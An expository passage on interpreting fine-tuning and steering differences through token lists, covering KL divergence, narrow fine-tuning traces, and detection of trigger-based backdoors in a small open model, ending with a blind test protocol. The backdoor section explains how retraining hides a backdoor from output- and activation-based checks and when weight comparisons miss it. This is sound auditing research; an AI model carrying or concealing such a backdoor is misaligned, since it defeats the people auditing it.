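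A small shift at an early choice can also change how often later words appear, even if the intervention never promotes those words. Suppose a story begins "She walked to the" and the intervention raises the probability of " beach" from 2% to 6%. If half of all beach stories mention sand, compared with 1% of other stories, the share of stories that mention sand rises from 2.0% to 3.9%. This can happen even if the intervention doesn't change the probability of " sand" in any given context. Comparing next-token probabilities would then reveal the change in " beach" but not the increase in " sand", which a word count would reveal.

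KL divergence makes the relationship exact. If P is the baseline model's distribution over whole texts and Q is the intervened model's, then

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ average of KL(qₜ‖pₜ)

where pₜ and qₜ are the two next-token distributions at position t, and the average runs over texts that the intervened model writes. A list taken at the end of the prompt covers only the first term of this sum. To measure the other terms, one can generate texts with the intervention, feed each to both versions of the model, and record the shifts at every position. Using only text from the baseline model would miss situations that it rarely gets into. In the example, only 2% of its stories would reach the beach.

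### Fine-tuned models with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain how a steering vector should be described. Fine-tuning gives a clearer test because someone chose the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky advice, to hide a secret word in a guessing game, or to love cats.

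The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over the texts. They then converted this average difference into tokens using the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt in which the model repeats words, and records which word the model then produces. Patchscope gave better token lists than the logit lens.

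For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", along with "these" and "should". The researchers also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model wrote about tripling one's risk and high-growth stocks, so the top tokens predicted the subject of the steered text very well in this case.

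GPT-5 mini scored the lists by judging whether each of the top 20 tokens was relevant to the training subject. Between 20% and 80% were relevant, depending on the kind of training and the model. These figures come from the best of the five positions, and the judge was given both the subject and the 100 most common words in the training data, which made connections easier to find. Minder and colleagues therefore also scored lists made from the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models, without subtracting one from the other. They left one model out of this comparison because its lists contained many programming tokens, which inflated its score.

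They also ran a blind test in which an agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and a set of steered and unsteered answers, with no hint about the subject. The agent could question both versions of the model before describing what the training had been for. Another model then graded the description from 1 to 5. For most kinds of training, a grade of 2 required roughly the right subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

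| Agent | Grade of 2 or higher | Grade of 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and steered text, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Lists and steered text, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually identified the subject but not the details. This is roughly what one would expect from a list of words, since "stocks" or "culinary" can reveal a topic but not a false claim about the right oven temperature. The agent also saw steered text, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done from the tokens alone.

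Minder and colleagues warn that their test models are artificial. When every training example shares one subject, the model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject, even on unrelated text. When they replaced the activations along the difference with the original model's values, predictions of the training data got worse, and in two of three models predictions of ordinary text improved. Mixing ordinary text into the training data, even at a tenth of its size, weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent reached an average grade above 2, though the mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The success rates above are therefore weak evidence about models trained on varied data.

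### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are hard to detect from any token list, because the model may behave exactly as before on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built backdoors into the small open model Qwen3.5-4B and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in each method's list. For example, if a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, " whale" should be near the top.

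They compared the original and fine-tuned models' output probabilities, activations and weights. For the weights, they took the directions in which fine-tuning had most changed each layer's output, and decoded them with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens or a refinement called the J++-lens. The J++-lens groups similar activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps in simple questions.

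On ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. The researchers then retrained each backdoor with a penalty for behaving differently from the original model when the trigger was absent. The target word fell far down the token lists based on outputs and activations, because the retraining had removed the trace those methods rely on. The trace remained in the weight differences, and decoding them with the J++-lens put a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

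The ordinary Jacobian lens was less useful. It improved the target's typical rank within individual layers in 10 of the 12 settings, but rarely improved its rank over all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The weight comparison missed the backdoor when the model's hidden units were reordered, which changes the weights but not the output. It also missed the backdoor when only the parts of the network that read from the residual stream were trained. The comparisons of outputs and activations detected the backdoor in both cases.

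Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one, the listed refusal words came from fine-tuning in general, not from the backdoor. A comparison with only the original model would have missed this. Their score also requires knowing the target word in advance, so it is useful for comparing methods, but an auditor can't use it alone to establish that a model has a backdoor.

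### A blind test for a single list

A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a list of shifted tokens predicts the model's text. The researcher first writes down a prediction, before generating anything. A good prediction names the words that should become more common, the kind of prompt on which this should happen, and something that should stay the same. An example is "On prompts about family events, the model will mention brides and marriage more often, but it won't become more positive." A prediction like "something to do with weddings" is too loose.

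The prompts should be held out, and only some should invite the concept. The texts should be long enough to include later word choices, so a few hundred tokens are better than 25. For each prompt, the researcher generates text with the intervention and with two nulls of matched KL divergence, using the same sampling settings. Each prompt should have a different pair of nulls, because if the whole test uses the same two, success shows only that the intervention differs from those two.

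A judge who doesn't know which text is which then picks the one that fits the prediction. With 30 unrelated prompts, guessing would give ten correct choices on average, 15 or more 4.3% of the time, and 16 or more 1.9% of the time. Running the judge again with a prediction from a different intervention's list is a useful check. If the judge still picks the same texts, they probably stand out for some other reason, such as broken grammar.

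A forced choice doesn't measure how strong the effect is, so the researcher should also let the judge answer "none of these" and count how often the predicted words appear in the intervened and baseline texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues told their judge to look for the literal words in the description as well as its themes, so a text that repeats "hair" fifteen times would pass easily. To distinguish a change of subject from mere repetition, the researcher can blank out the listed tokens in all three texts before the judge reads them. If the judge can still identify the intervened text, the list has predicted something about the writing beyond its own tokens.
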